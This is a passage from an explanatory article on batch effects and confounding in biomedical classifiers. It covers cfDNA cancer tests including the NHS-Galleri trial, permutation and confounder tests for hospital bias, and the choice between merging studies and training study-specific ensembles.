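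Suppose, as an invented example, that healthy fragments average 167 DNA letters and tumour fragments average 145. In a patient's blood, the tumour supplies 15% of the fragments from a region it has copied and 5% from a region it has lost. The average lengths for the two regions are then 163.7 and 165.9 letters, a difference of 2.2. If a second laboratory's methods add 3 letters to every average, it will measure 166.7 and 168.9, but the difference will still be 2.2. A healthy person should have a difference near zero in either laboratory.

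The subtraction cancels only effects that are the same in both regions. A kit that handles some DNA sequences better than others could still leave a difference between them. The method should also have less signal to use in cancers that rarely gain or lose chromosome regions, such as mesothelioma. The full version of Fate-AI adds methylation data for the tumour type.

De Falco and colleagues trained Fate-AI on their own samples and tested it on other groups' data:

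| Cancer | Test data | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast | Multi-cancer public dataset | 1.00 |
| Colorectal | Multi-cancer public dataset | 1.00 |
| Lung | Multi-cancer public dataset | 0.90 |
| Melanoma | Separate melanoma dataset | 0.94 |
| Colorectal | Separate colorectal dataset | 0.76 |

Within their own samples, the full version had AUCs of 0.89 for breast, 0.88 for colorectal and 0.90 for lung cancer. It performed at least as well in the multi-cancer dataset. De Falco and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the test patients having more tumour DNA in their blood. Testing on patients whose cancers are easier to detect can hide a loss of performance from batch effects, so a high AUC in an outside cohort is hard to interpret without knowing how much tumour DNA its patients had.

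Fate-AI performed less well on the second colorectal dataset, which had no methylation data and left it with fragment features alone. It detected 81% of the cancers but correctly identified only 62% of the healthy donors as cancer-free. Software that estimates the share of tumour DNA did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.81. Fate-AI clearly outperformed that same software on melanoma, so the weak result in one cohort doesn't mean that the approach fails. But the two colorectal results differ too much for either to reliably predict performance at a new hospital.

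### A methylation test that changed little across batches

*Cost-effective methylome sequencing of cell-free DNA for accurately detecting and locating cancer* (Stackpole, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) reports steadier results. Its method, cfMethyl-Seq, measures methylation in the parts of the genome where it is most informative. The study applied it to 217 patients with colon, liver, lung or stomach cancer and 191 people without cancer, some of whom had other diseases such as hepatitis or diabetes. With random splits, the AUC was 0.974.

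The samples came from hospitals at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and from two commercial suppliers. One supplier provided 200 cancer samples and 69 controls, and the other provided only controls. Across all the samples, including some that later failed quality checks, source alone would predict cancer with an AUC of about 0.73. Source was therefore confounded with cancer status, though less than in the colorectal study.

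Stackpole and colleagues compared each stricter split with a random split that had the same numbers of training and test samples. This avoids the ambiguity about training size in the colorectal study.

| Test | AUC | AUC with a random split of the same size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New processing batches | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| Train on UCLA, test on commercial samples | 0.992 | 0.982 |
| Train on commercial samples, test on UCLA | 0.954 | 0.951 |
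| Controls matched to patients by age | 0.948 | 0.931 |

None of the differences is large, but the confidence intervals are wide. For new processing batches, the interval runs from 0.82 to 1.00, so these tests could have missed a moderate loss.

The researchers' method of choosing features probably helped. They looked for methylation differences between solid tumours and adjacent normal tissue from the same patient, so age, diet and hospital were the same for both samples. They then kept only features that also distinguished tumours from the blood of 30 people without cancer. A batch signature in the patients' blood was therefore unlikely to influence which features entered the classifier, although it could still affect their weights.

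The researchers also tested the classifier on 66 plasma samples that another laboratory had sequenced by a different method. The two sets of features specific to cancer had AUCs of 0.998 and 0.956 for liver cancer, so they still ranked patients well. But the scores had different ranges on the new platform, so the cutoffs learned by the classifier's final stage, a random forest that combines several scores, no longer applied. The researchers had to replace the random forest with a linear model.

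### Galleri in people without a diagnosis

A screening trial avoids the main source of handling bias. Everyone gives blood before anyone knows who has cancer, so samples from future patients and controls come from the same clinics, in the same tubes, with the same delays before processing. The largest such trial of a cfDNA classifier, in England, recently reported results.

GRAIL's Galleri test looks for signs of more than 50 cancers in the methylation of cell-free DNA. *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer*, a 2026 review, summarises the test's earlier validation in a case-control study, in which researchers recruited people with diagnosed cancer and people without it in the United States and Canada. Specificity was 99.5% and overall sensitivity was 51.5%. Sensitivity rose from 16.8% at stage I to 40.4% at stage II, 77.0% at stage III and 90.1% at stage IV.

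The NHS-Galleri trial randomly assigned 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 to receive the test or not. As *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* explains, the trial added the test to usual care over three annual rounds. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* gives the results for those who received it:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
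| People tested | 70,325 | 64,498 | 62,323 |
| Positive, with cancer | 419 | 261 | 257 |
| Positive, without cancer | 303 | 257 | 304 |
| Negative, with cancer | 708 | 702 | 704 |
| Sensitivity | 37.2% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Share of positives with cancer | 58.0% | 50.4% | 45.8% |

Specificity stayed almost the same, but sensitivity fell. In PATHFINDER, an earlier and much smaller screening study in the United States, 92 of 6,662 participants tested positive and only 35 of them (38%) had cancer, according to *The Terminator*, a 2026 commentary. In the first English round, 58% of those who tested positive had cancer. The test found cancer in similar shares of participants, about 0.5% in PATHFINDER and 0.6% in England. Most of the difference comes from false positives, which made up 0.9% of participants in PATHFINDER and only 0.4% in England.

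### Batch reliance or a different population?

A classifier that recognised only how clinics handled samples would flag people with and without cancer equally often in a screening trial. In the first English round, the test flagged 37.2% of people with cancer and 0.44% of people without it, a ratio of about 85 to 1, so it clearly detects cancer.

The steady specificity also limits how far measurements can have shifted between the case-control study and the trial, because even a small shift would noticeably change the false positive rate at such a strict threshold. If the scores of healthy people follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 0.5% false positives, raising every score by 0.3 standard deviations would increase the rate to 1.1%. A downward shift could reduce sensitivity, but the slight fall in false positives, from 0.5% to 0.44%, corresponds to a shift of only about 0.04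 standard deviations. If the scores of cancer patients were about equally spread out, that shift would reduce sensitivity by less than two percentage points.

But steady specificity doesn't rule out a shortcut in the original case-control study. If the way clinics handled patients' blood had raised the patients' scores, the study would have overestimated sensitivity. Sensitivity would then fall in a screening trial, while the results for healthy people stayed the same. This could explain part of the fall from 51.5% to 37.2%.

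A change in population seems sufficient to explain the fall, though. Patients in a case-control study already have a diagnosis, often because of symptoms. The trial also counted cancers diagnosed only after the blood test, and some of these would have been small when the participant gave blood. Overall sensitivity depends heavily on the mix of stages. With the stage-specific sensitivities from the case-control study, it would be 56% in a group with equal numbers in each stage, but 39% if half the cancers were stage I, a quarter stage II and an eighth each stages III and IV.

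Sensitivity also depends on the types of cancer included. In the trial, it was between 47.6% and 63.4% for a group of 12 cancers, much higher than for all cancers together.

The best evidence for the population explanation comes from within the trial. Sensitivity fell by ten points between the first and second rounds, almost as much as between the case-control study and the first round. Specificity stayed the same, and there was no sign of a measurement shift. The first round had already found many of the cancers that release the most DNA, so those left for the second were harder to detect. Comparing sensitivity in the two studies for the same cancer type and stage would show whether any difference remains that sample handling could explain.

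A test can also work as a classifier without achieving its medical purpose. Gibbs (2026), in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*, reports that the NHS trial missed its main goal because the combined number of stage III and IV diagnoses didn't differ between the groups. There were fewer diagnoses at stage IV alone and more at stages I and II. The main goal depends on how early the test finds cancers and what doctors can do about them, so batch effects or a poor validation split would not explain why the trial missed it.

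Most developers can't run a trial of this size, but they can copy its main protection at lower cost. Some long-running health studies freeze blood from thousands of people and record who later develops cancer. Researchers can take samples from the people who were later diagnosed and match each with a sample from someone who wasn't, collected at the same clinic in the same month. Both sets of samples will then have been handled the same way, although years in a freezer may have weakened the signal in both.

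## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on batch

Matching patients and controls protects a study that hasn't started yet. Someone judging an existing classifier usually has only its scores, the true labels and a record of where each sample came from. Several checks need nothing more, while others involve retraining the classifier. This invented dataset shows how they work:

| Hospital | Cases | Controls | Case-control pairs within the hospital |
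| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| All | 140 | 160 | 5,000 |

Suppose a classifier trained on these samples has an AUC of 0.83 in random-split cross-validation.

### A baseline from the hospital alone

The first check scores each sample without using its profile. The score is the share of cases at the sample's hospital: 0.8 at A, 0.1 at B and 0.5 at C. Predicting "case" for everyone at A, "control" for everyone at B and guessing at C gives 80 + 90 + 50 = 220 correct predictions for the 300 people, or 73%.

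The AUC compares each of the 140 cases with each of the 160 controls, which gives 22,400 pairs. Ranking people by hospital orders 15,700 pairs correctly and 1,700 incorrectly. The other 5,000 are ties because both people come from the same hospital. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (15,700 + 2,500)/22,400, or 0.81.

The classifier's 0.83 is barely higher, so it may be relying on the hospital, but it could also have reached 0.83 purely by detecting disease. The baseline shows only how much a classifier could gain from knowing the hospital. In the colorectal cancer blood test, institution alone was a strong predictor, yet the classifier still worked fairly well when institutions were balanced.

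The same calculation works for plates, processing dates and tube types. When there are many small plates, the share of cases on each plate has to be calculated from the training folds only, because otherwise a plate with one sample predicts that sample's label perfectly.

### The AUC within each hospital

Only 5,000 of the 22,400 pairs (22%) lie within one hospital, so the pooled AUC mostly compares people from different hospitals. The within-hospital AUC uses only the other comparisons, where recognising the hospital can't help. It takes the scores that samples received when they were in the test fold, and counts how often a case scores higher than a control from the same hospital:

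| Hospital | AUC | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 1,600 | 960 |
| B | 0.62 | 900 | 558 |
| C | 0.58 | 2,500 | 1,450 |
| All | 0.59 | 5,000 | 2,968 |

Weighting each hospital by its number of pairs gives an overall within-hospital AUC of 2,968/5,000, or 0.59. If the classifier also orders 15,700 of the 17,400 pairs from different hospitals correctly, as the hospital baseline does, its pooled AUC is (2,968 + 15,700)/22,400, or 0.83, despite its poor ranking within hospitals. Ordering every within-hospital pair correctly would raise the pooled AUC only to 0.92.

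The within-hospital AUC is less precise because it uses fewer pairs. For a classifier with no signal, the variance of the AUC is about (*m* + *n* + 1)/(12*mn*), with *m* cases and *n* controls. That gives a standard error of 0.10 at hospital B, which has only ten cases, and 0.04 for the three hospitals combined. The AUC of 0.59 is a little over two standard errors above chance, so this classifier has probably learned a little about the disease.

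A classifier can have a low within-hospital AUC without relying on batch. Hospital A's 20 controls, for example, may have a disease similar to that of the cases, which would make them harder to distinguish from cases than B's healthy volunteers are. A high within-hospital AUC can also be misleading. If A processed its cases and controls on separate plates, a classifier that relies on differences between plates would do well within A. Where plates contain both cases and controls, calculating the AUC within each plate would reveal this.

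### Comparing controls from different hospitals

The next check is whether the classifier's scores predict the hospital among controls. None of the controls has the disease, so it can't explain a difference in scores between hospitals. If hospital A has 20 controls and hospital B has 90, there are 1,800 pairs with one control from each. If the control from A scores higher in 1,440 of them, the scores separate the hospitals with an AUC of 0.80. The AUC expected by chance is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.07.

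Including the cases would invalidate the check, because hospital A has more of them. The 80 cases at A can be separately compared with the ten at B in the same way.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the mathematical basis for using AUC to test whether scores are independent of group. If they are, every classifier that predicts the group from the scores has an AUC of 1/2, so a test of whether the AUC is 1/2 also tests independence. The paper recommends two rank tests for this, Brunner-Munzel and Fligner-Policello. But an AUC of 0.5 from the raw scores doesn't prove independence. Controls at A could all have middling scores while those at B have either very high or very low ones, so it's worth plotting the scores too.

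If controls at A and B score differently, their false positive rates can differ too. At a given threshold, the classifier might flag 12 of the 20 controls at A (60%) but 9 of the 90 at B (10%). The platelet classifier trained at the Netherlands Cancer Institute flagged almost every control from another hospital. Comparing false positive rates doesn't identify the cause, since controls at A may be older or their blood may have waited longer before processing. Comparing controls of the same age would help separate these explanations.

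### Predicting the hospital from the selected features

If the developer has published the gene list, researchers can train a new model to predict the hospital from those genes, again separately among cases and controls. Dawood, Eastwood and colleagues did a similar test with gene groups and source sites in breast tumours, though without separating patients by label.

If several kinds of model fail to predict the hospital despite having enough samples, that is reassuring, because the classifier then has little hospital signal to use. Success is harder to interpret because, as the chest X-ray experiments with patient age showed, a model can encode an attribute equally well whether or not its predictions depend heavily on it.

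Comparing the selected genes with random sets of genes can help show whether the selection step favoured genes affected by batch. Suppose 50 selected genes predict which of the three hospitals a control came from with a balanced accuracy of 85%, while random sets of 50 genes typically reach 60% (guessing would give 33%). Selection then probably did favour batch-affected genes, as it did in the simulations by Soneson and colleagues. The random sets should match the selected genes in average activity and variability, since highly variable genes may carry more of every kind of signal.

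### Shuffling labels within hospitals

Another way to find out whether a classifier has learned anything besides the hospital is to retrain it on labels that contain no other information:

1. Leave every profile and hospital unchanged.
2. Shuffle the labels among the samples of each hospital, so that A still has 80 cases and 20 controls. Do this separately for the training and test samples.
3. Train the classifier from scratch on the shuffled labels, and calculate its AUC on the shuffled test labels.
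4. Repeat many times, and compare the results with the AUC for the real labels.

A method that recognises hospitals perfectly will have an AUC of about 0.81 when labels are shuffled within each hospital. If the real AUC of 0.83 lies within the spread of the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that the classifier has learned the disease. Researchers more often shuffle labels across all hospitals, which misses this problem because it breaks the link between hospital and label. The shuffled AUCs then centre on 0.5, so a classifier that only recognises hospitals passes the test easily.

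Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, calls this a restricted permutation test. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm isn't learning the label, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels. In one simulation, disease affected the features and had a correlation of 0.8 with the confounder. The shuffled AUCs were near 0.9, but the real one was about 0.98 (p < 0.0001), so the classifier had learned the disease. In another, disease had no effect on the features. The real AUC was still about 0.75, but it fell inside the shuffled range (p = 0.59).

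The test assumes that samples within a hospital are interchangeable apart from the disease. If hospital A put cases and controls on separate plates, shuffling also breaks the link between plate and label, so any plate effect counts as disease signal. Repeated samples from one patient also break the assumption. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) describes a related test for classifiers that recognise the person instead of the disease.

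Chaibub Neto also proposed using the average shuffled AUC to measure how much of the confounder an algorithm had learned. The null hypothesis for this second test is that it has learned none, in which case the average should be close to 0.5. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, applied it to a study of Parkinson's disease that recorded people walking with their phones. Participants with the disease were older than the controls and more often female. The researchers shuffled labels within six groups defined by age and sex:

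| Adjustment | Average shuffled AUC | p-value for learning age and sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | About 0.7 | < 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Weighting patients to balance age and sex | Closer to 0.5 | < 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Matching patients on age and sex | About 0.5 | 0.51 and 0.58 |

The two p-values for matching are for logistic regression and a random forest. Without adjustment, the classifiers had a real AUC above 0.81, which the researchers estimated would be about 0.66 without the contribution of age and sex. Coarse groups hid part of the problem, as the shuffled AUC was much lower with two age bands than with four. Grouping samples by hospital could have the same effect when the real differences lie between plates.

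A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) showed in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* that this second use of the test is biased. In the three-hospital example, after labels are shuffled within hospitals, about 90 of the 140 people labelled as cases really have the disease, compared with 50 of the 160 labelled as controls. A perfect disease test would therefore still predict the shuffled labels, with an AUC of 0.67, even though it ignores the hospital.

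For a linear model with standardised variables, the average covariance between a feature *X* and the shuffled labels is

θ(*XH*) θ(*HY*) + θ(*XY*) θ(*HY*)²

where θ(*XH*) is the effect of the hospital on the feature, θ(*HY*) is the link between hospital and disease, and θ(*XY*) is the effect of the disease on the feature. Only the first term comes from confounding. The second disappears if the feature contains no disease signal, or if hospital and disease are unrelated.

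The shuffled AUC of 0.7 in the Parkinson's study therefore probably includes some disease signal, and the corrected 0.66 is probably too low. The result for matching is more reliable, because matching removes the link between confounder and disease, making both terms zero. This problem doesn't affect the original test of whether a classifier has learned the disease.

Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, use restricted permutations to measure bias before deciding which variables to adjust for, instead of adjusting for every recorded variable. That aim seems sensible, but if they interpret performance after shuffling the same way, the bias found in 2019 would also affect their measurements.

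### The partial and full confounder tests

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, offers two tests that work on finished scores, without retraining:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a small p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial confounder test | Among people with the same label, the score doesn't depend on the hospital | The hospital biases the classifier |
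| Full confounder test | Among people from the same hospital, the score doesn't depend on the label | The hospital is not the only thing driving the classifier |

A small p-value is a good result on one test and a bad result on the other. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, which used both tests on models trained on UK Biobank brain scans, interprets them the same way. A classifier can have small p-values on both, which would mean it has learned the disease and is also biased by the hospital.

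The partial test extends the comparison of controls to all labels at once. It models how hospital depends on label and generates many rearrangements of the hospital names that preserve this relation. With two labels and three hospitals, this is close to shuffling the names separately among cases and among controls. The test then computes R², the share of the variation in scores that hospital accounts for. The p-value is the share of rearrangements whose R² is at least as high as the R² of the real hospital names.

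No test of this kind can be valid for every possible distribution and still have useful power, so some assumption is unavoidable. Spisak's tests assume nothing about how the scores are distributed, but they need a good model of how hospital and label are related. When both are categories, that model is a table of counts, so the assumption is fairly safe. Simpler methods, such as the partial rank correlations Chaibub Neto and colleagues used in 2019, are riskier. In Spisak's simulations, these correlations produced too many false positives when relations were even slightly non-linear.

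Spisak applied the partial test to a logistic regression that predicted autism diagnosis from the connections between brain regions. The brain scans came from 402 people with autism and 464 without it, and were collected at many imaging centres.

| Correction for imaging centre | AUC | Variation in scores due to centre (R²) | p-value, partial test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.71 | 16.9% | < 0.0001 |
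| Regressing the centre out of each feature | 0.75 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| ComBat | 0.75 | 5.0% | 0.009 |

ComBat reduced the bias but did not remove it. The p-value of 1.0 for regression is also unusual, since it means scores differed less between centres than in practically every rearrangement, perhaps because the correction forced the centres' averages to match.

Centre accounted for only 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis, so a baseline that predicted diagnosis from centre alone would have shown little sign of a problem. Yet the uncorrected classifier's scores depended heavily on centre. This dependence seems to have lowered the classifier's performance rather than inflated it, since the AUC rose after correction. Spisak notes that the uncorrected model might label every participant from one of the centres as a control.

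Small studies can easily miss such a bias. In Spisak's simulations, a confounder that explained about 4% of the variation in predictions was detected at least 94% of the time with 1,000 samples. With 100 samples, a confounder that explained 12% was detected 75% to 98% of the time, and with 50 samples the detection rate could be as low as 50%. In a large study, a bias too small to matter may still produce a tiny p-value, so the R² should also be reported.

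### Blank samples and uninformative features

Negative controls are measurements that shouldn't contain any disease signal. For example, a laboratory can put blanks, which are tubes of water or clean buffer, through the same steps as the patients' samples. If the classifier consistently gives higher scores to blanks from hospital A's runs than to blanks from hospital B's, it is responding to reagents or instruments.

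Blanks are very different from real samples, though, so a classifier can score them erratically. A better test is to divide one large pool of plasma or stool into portions and include one in every run. Any difference in score between portions must then come from processing. Neither test can detect effects that arise before the control is added, such as those of a long wait at the clinic.

Uninformative features serve the same purpose when no control samples exist. They include background readings, probes that match no human gene, synthetic molecules added in a fixed amount, and the total number of DNA fragments sequenced. A new classifier trained only on these features should have an AUC near 0.5. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes separated ovarian cancers from controls perfectly using instrument noise, which showed that processing and disease were confounded in that dataset.

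Such a result describes the data, but the classifier may not use those features. Some features assumed to be uninformative may also reflect disease. For example, the amount of cell-free DNA in blood can rise in cancer, so the number of fragments sequenced may not be a clean control.

### Feature attribution

Feature-attribution methods such as SHAP divide a classifier's score for each sample among its input features. For an omics profile, they produce a list of genes, each of which may be there because of disease, batch or both.

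A feature-importance ranking can also hide a batch signature that is spread over many features. Suppose the strongest disease gene adds 0.5 to a score, while 1,000 other genes each add 0.003 whenever the sample comes from hospital A. The disease gene ranks first, but the other genes together add 3, six times as much. When genes vary together, the method may also divide importance between them quite arbitrarily.

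Comparing attributions between controls at two hospitals is more useful than ranking features over all samples. It shows which genes raise the scores at hospital A, and a biologist may recognise them. If they were platelet-activation genes, the time the blood stood before processing would be an obvious possible cause. One way to test this would be to leave blood from the same people standing for different times and score each tube.

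### Tumour-image models tested within sites and grades

*When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* tested five models that make predictions from tumour images in The Cancer Genome Atlas, and the within-site AUC made a large difference. The study included only sites with at least five patients in each class and weighted them by their number of pairs.

| Prediction | AUC, all patients | AUC within source sites |
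| --- | --- | --- |
| High mutation burden | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Older age | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| *TP53* mutation | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.79 |

These drops include the effect of cancer type, which probably explains most of them. When the researchers used a related model and grouped patients by cancer type instead of site, the AUC fell by similar amounts (0.24 for mutation burden, 0.08 for age and 0.06 for *TP53*).

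A second test looked for site effects within cancer types by checking whether certain institutions were overrepresented among the 10% of patients with the highest scores. The researchers compared the result with 1,000 permutations that accounted for differences in how common the label was. Certain institutions were overrepresented for mutation burden (p ≤ 0.012) and age (p ≤ 0.002) in all five models, and for *TP53* in four. This is better evidence of a site signal than the fall in AUC, though real differences between the institutions' patients could also cause the overrepresentation.

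In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to biological confounders. They grouped patients by tumour grade, mutation burden or another biomarker, and used permutation tests to check whether a model's AUC differed between the groups. In their replies in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, they reported an AUC for predicting *TP53* mutation in breast cancer of 0.84 across all grades, but about 0.73 for models trained and tested within a single grade. The single-grade models were trained on fewer patients, which may explain part of the drop.

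A model for predicting *TP53* mutations in endometrial cancer performed worse when the association between mutation and tumour grade changed. Its AUC among high-grade tumours was 0.70 in the original dataset but only 0.36 in another. *TP53* mutations were more common in high-grade tumours in the first dataset and less common in the second. Testing within sites would not have revealed the model's dependence on grade, so a site check can't replace checks for known biological confounders.

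### When nobody recorded the batches

Unlike most of these checks, DECAT, the framework in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, does not need a list of batches. It trains simple predictors on two reference groups of patients and applies them to a third group with a different mix. If the predictors rank the third group's patients similarly, but their predictions are unstable when the mix changes, DECAT flags a spurious signal. If the evidence is unclear, it returns "indeterminate".

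DECAT's main weakness is that the change in patient mix has to involve the confounder. In simulations where the two were unrelated, it detected only 4% to 5% of confounded predictions. Its results also depended on the image model. For *TP53* in breast cancer, it flagged one model in 68% of data splits and another in none, even though their AUCs were 0.13 and 0.15 lower among tumours without oestrogen receptors than among all tumours. The absence of a flag is therefore only weak evidence that a model isn't confounded.

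Talbot and Ke (2026), in *Detecting Batch Heterogeneity via Likelihood Clustering*, look for hidden batches in tests that count gene copies. Their method calculates how well a statistical model fits each sample, then tests whether these values form one group or two. The model accounts for extra or missing gene copies, so samples from patients who have them still fit well. It doesn't account for degraded reagents or pipetting errors, so two groups suggest a hidden batch rather than a difference in disease.

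The groups this test finds could take the place of hospitals in the earlier checks, although the test itself doesn't examine a disease classifier. Extending it to gene expression or gut microbe data would be harder, because it needs a model that already accounts for the biological differences between patients.

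## Training on several studies: one pooled model or one model per study

If a classifier fails these checks, training on more studies may help, as it did for the gut microbiome classifiers. Merging pools all the samples and trains one classifier on them. A study-specific ensemble trains a separate classifier on each study and combines their predictions. Merging gives the classifier more samples to learn from, but it also lets the classifier learn to tell the studies apart, a shortcut that doesn't exist within a single study.

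### The two procedures

Merging is the simpler one:

1. Keep the features that every study measured.
2. Put the studies on a common scale, with or without batch correction.
3. Stack the tables, leave out the study column, and train one classifier.

Patil and Parmigiani proposed the multi-study ensemble in 2018 as an alternative:

1. Train a classifier on each study alone.
2. Apply each classifier to the other training studies and record how well it does.
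3. Give each classifier a weight, with larger weights for those that transfer well.
4. Score a new patient with every classifier, and take the weighted average of the scores.

A classifier trained on only one study can't learn to tell cases from controls by which study they came from, but batch effects within that study can still bias it.

There are several ways to set the weights. Suppose study A has 900 samples, and B and C have 50 each. When each study's classifier is tested on the other two studies, the average AUC is 0.75 for A's classifier, 0.70 for B's and 0.55 for C's. The three classifiers give a new patient scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3.

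| Weights | Rule | A | B | C | Patient's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Same for every study | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Sample size | Share of all samples | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Cross-study | How far the AUC on other studies exceeds 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Stacking finds the weights by regression. Every classifier predicts every training sample, which gives a matrix with one row per sample and one column per classifier. The regression then fits the non-negative weights that best reproduce the true labels from these predictions. Unlike the cross-study rule in the table, stacking accounts for classifiers that make nearly the same predictions.

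The stacking table usually includes each classifier's predictions for the samples it trained on, which overstate its accuracy. If the studies are of equal size, these predictions make up a tenth of each column with ten studies but half with two. With only two studies, stacking therefore rewards a classifier for fitting its own study almost as much as for transferring to the other.

The right weights also depend on where the classifier will be used. Parmigiani (2022) distinguishes "generalist" training, for use in a new study, from "specialist" training, for new patients like those in one of the existing studies. Weighting models by how well they predict in other studies suits generalist training, but specialist training should probably give extra weight to the study that the new patients resemble.

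### Estimating one mean from three studies

A simple average is enough to show the trade-off. Suppose researchers want the average level of a protein across many hospitals, and have only studies A, B and C. Each study's true mean differs from the overall mean by a random amount with variance *t*. Patients vary around their own study's mean with variance *s*. With weights *w*ₖ and study sizes *n*ₖ, the variance of the weighted average is

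Σ *w*ₖ² (*t* + *s*/*n*ₖ)

Pooling all 1,000 patients gives the three study means weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so the variance is 0.815*t* + 0.001*s*. With equal weights, it is 0.333*t* + 0.0046*s*. Equal weighting depends less on the peculiarities of study A, but it makes poorer use of A's patients, each of whom counts for only an eighteenth as much as a patient in B or C.

Equal weighting is better than pooling once *t* exceeds about 0.0074*s*. The standard deviation between studies is then only 9% of the standard deviation between patients, so even slight differences between studies can make pooling worse when one study dominates the pooled data. The table sets *s* to 1 and also includes the best possible weights, which are proportional to 1/(*t* + *s*/*n*ₖ).

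| Variance between studies (*t*) | Pooling | Equal weights | Best weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0046 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0074 | 0.0070 | 0.0070 | 0.0053 |
| 0.1 | 0.0825 | 0.0379 | 0.0377 |

The best weights match pooling when the studies are identical and approach equal weights as the studies diverge. Choosing them requires knowing *t*, which is hard to estimate from three studies.

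### The threshold for regression

In Patil and Parmigiani's simulations, ensembles of single-study models predicted better than one model trained on the merged data when the features' effects varied from study to study. When the effects were the same in every study, merging was better for every learning algorithm tested except random forests.

Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning*, proved when each approach wins for linear regression. They assume that the outcomes in study *k* follow

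*Y*ₖ = *X*ₖβ + *Z*ₖγₖ + εₖ

where β holds the effects that all studies share, γₖ holds the study's own departures from them, and εₖ is chance error. *Z*ₖ contains the features in *X*ₖ whose effects vary. The measure of heterogeneity is the sum of the variances of the departures, divided by the number of features.

If all the departures have the same variance, the ensemble has the lower expected squared error in a new study exactly when heterogeneity is at or above a single threshold. If the variances differ, the threshold becomes an interval. Merging has the lower error below the interval and the ensemble has the lower error above it, but the theorem doesn't show which is better in between.

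With one feature and a very large number of studies of *n* patients each, the threshold is approximately

σ²/((*n* − 2)*v*)

where σ² is the variance of the chance error and *v* is the variance of the feature. If both are 1 and each study has 50 patients, the threshold is 0.021, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14 in the feature's effect. Larger studies lower the threshold, because a classifier trained on one of them alone is already fairly reliable.

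The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The relation between features and outcome is linear.
- All studies measure the features on the same scale.
- The departures average zero over studies and are uncorrelated with each other.
- The weights are fixed in advance, and it is known which effects vary.

Omics data rarely meet all of these conditions. They also tend to have more features than samples, so researchers need a penalised method such as ridge regression, for which the threshold also depends on the penalty and the unknown true effects. Guan and colleagues expect merging to predict better in that setting if there are enough studies. Adding studies eventually gives the pooled table more samples than features, but each separate classifier still has too little data.

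They tried the rule on gut microbiome data, predicting women's cholesterol from age and bacterial gene markers. For the first test, they split one Chinese study at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The estimated heterogeneity, expressed as a standard deviation, was 0.005, well below the thresholds of 0.266 for ordinary regression and 0.050 for ridge regression. Merging had the lower error, as predicted.

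For the second test, they trained on the Chinese study and a European one, and tested on a third. Heterogeneity was 18.3, above the upper thresholds of 15.2 and 4.4, and the ensemble had the lower error. The rule was therefore right in both tests, but the second is weak evidence because they estimated heterogeneity from only two studies and tested on only 32 samples from 13 women.

### Ensembles against batch correction in tuberculosis

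Many researchers would correct for batch effects and then merge the data. Zhang, Johnson and Parmigiani (2019), in *Robustifying genomic classifiers to batch effects via ensemble learning*, compared this approach with an ensemble, using gene expression data from people infected with tuberculosis. They applied ComBat to the merged data but not to the ensemble's.

In the simulations, the classifiers predicted which infected people would progress towards active disease. The researchers drew three batches of 20 people from an African study, half of whom would progress, and changed the mean and variance of the genes by different amounts in each batch. They tested the classifiers on 399 people from a second African study. Merging the batches after ComBat gave a higher AUC than the ensemble when the means didn't shift and the variances changed by a factor of less than three, but the ensemble did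 better when the batch effects were severe. The pattern was the same with larger batches and with five batches.

The simulated batch effects followed the model that ComBat assumes, so the comparison should, if anything, favour ComBat. But the main comparison included no average shifts between zero and 3 units (about two and a half standard deviations of a typical gene), and many real batch effects fall in that range. Every batch also had equal numbers of both outcomes, so the simulations don't show whether an ensemble stops a classifier from using batch as a shortcut.

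To test on real differences, the researchers used three studies of active and latent tuberculosis, from Africa, India and the United States. They trained on two and tested on the third. The last three columns show how often, in 100 resamplings of the test patients, the ensemble had a higher AUC than merging after ComBat.

| Test study | Active disease in the two training studies | Sample-size weights | Cross-study weights | Stacking |
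| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 57% and 50% | 97% | 91% | 94% |
| India | 13% and 50% | 84% | 48% | 76% |
| United States | 13% and 57% | 73% | 85% | 20% |

Weighting by sample size gave the most consistent advantage, even though those weights don't depend on how well a classifier transfers between studies. Stacking failed on the American study because it gave most of the weight to a support vector machine trained on the African study. That classifier did well in both training studies but worse than the others in the American one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to having only two training studies, the number at which stacking gives the least importance to performance across studies.

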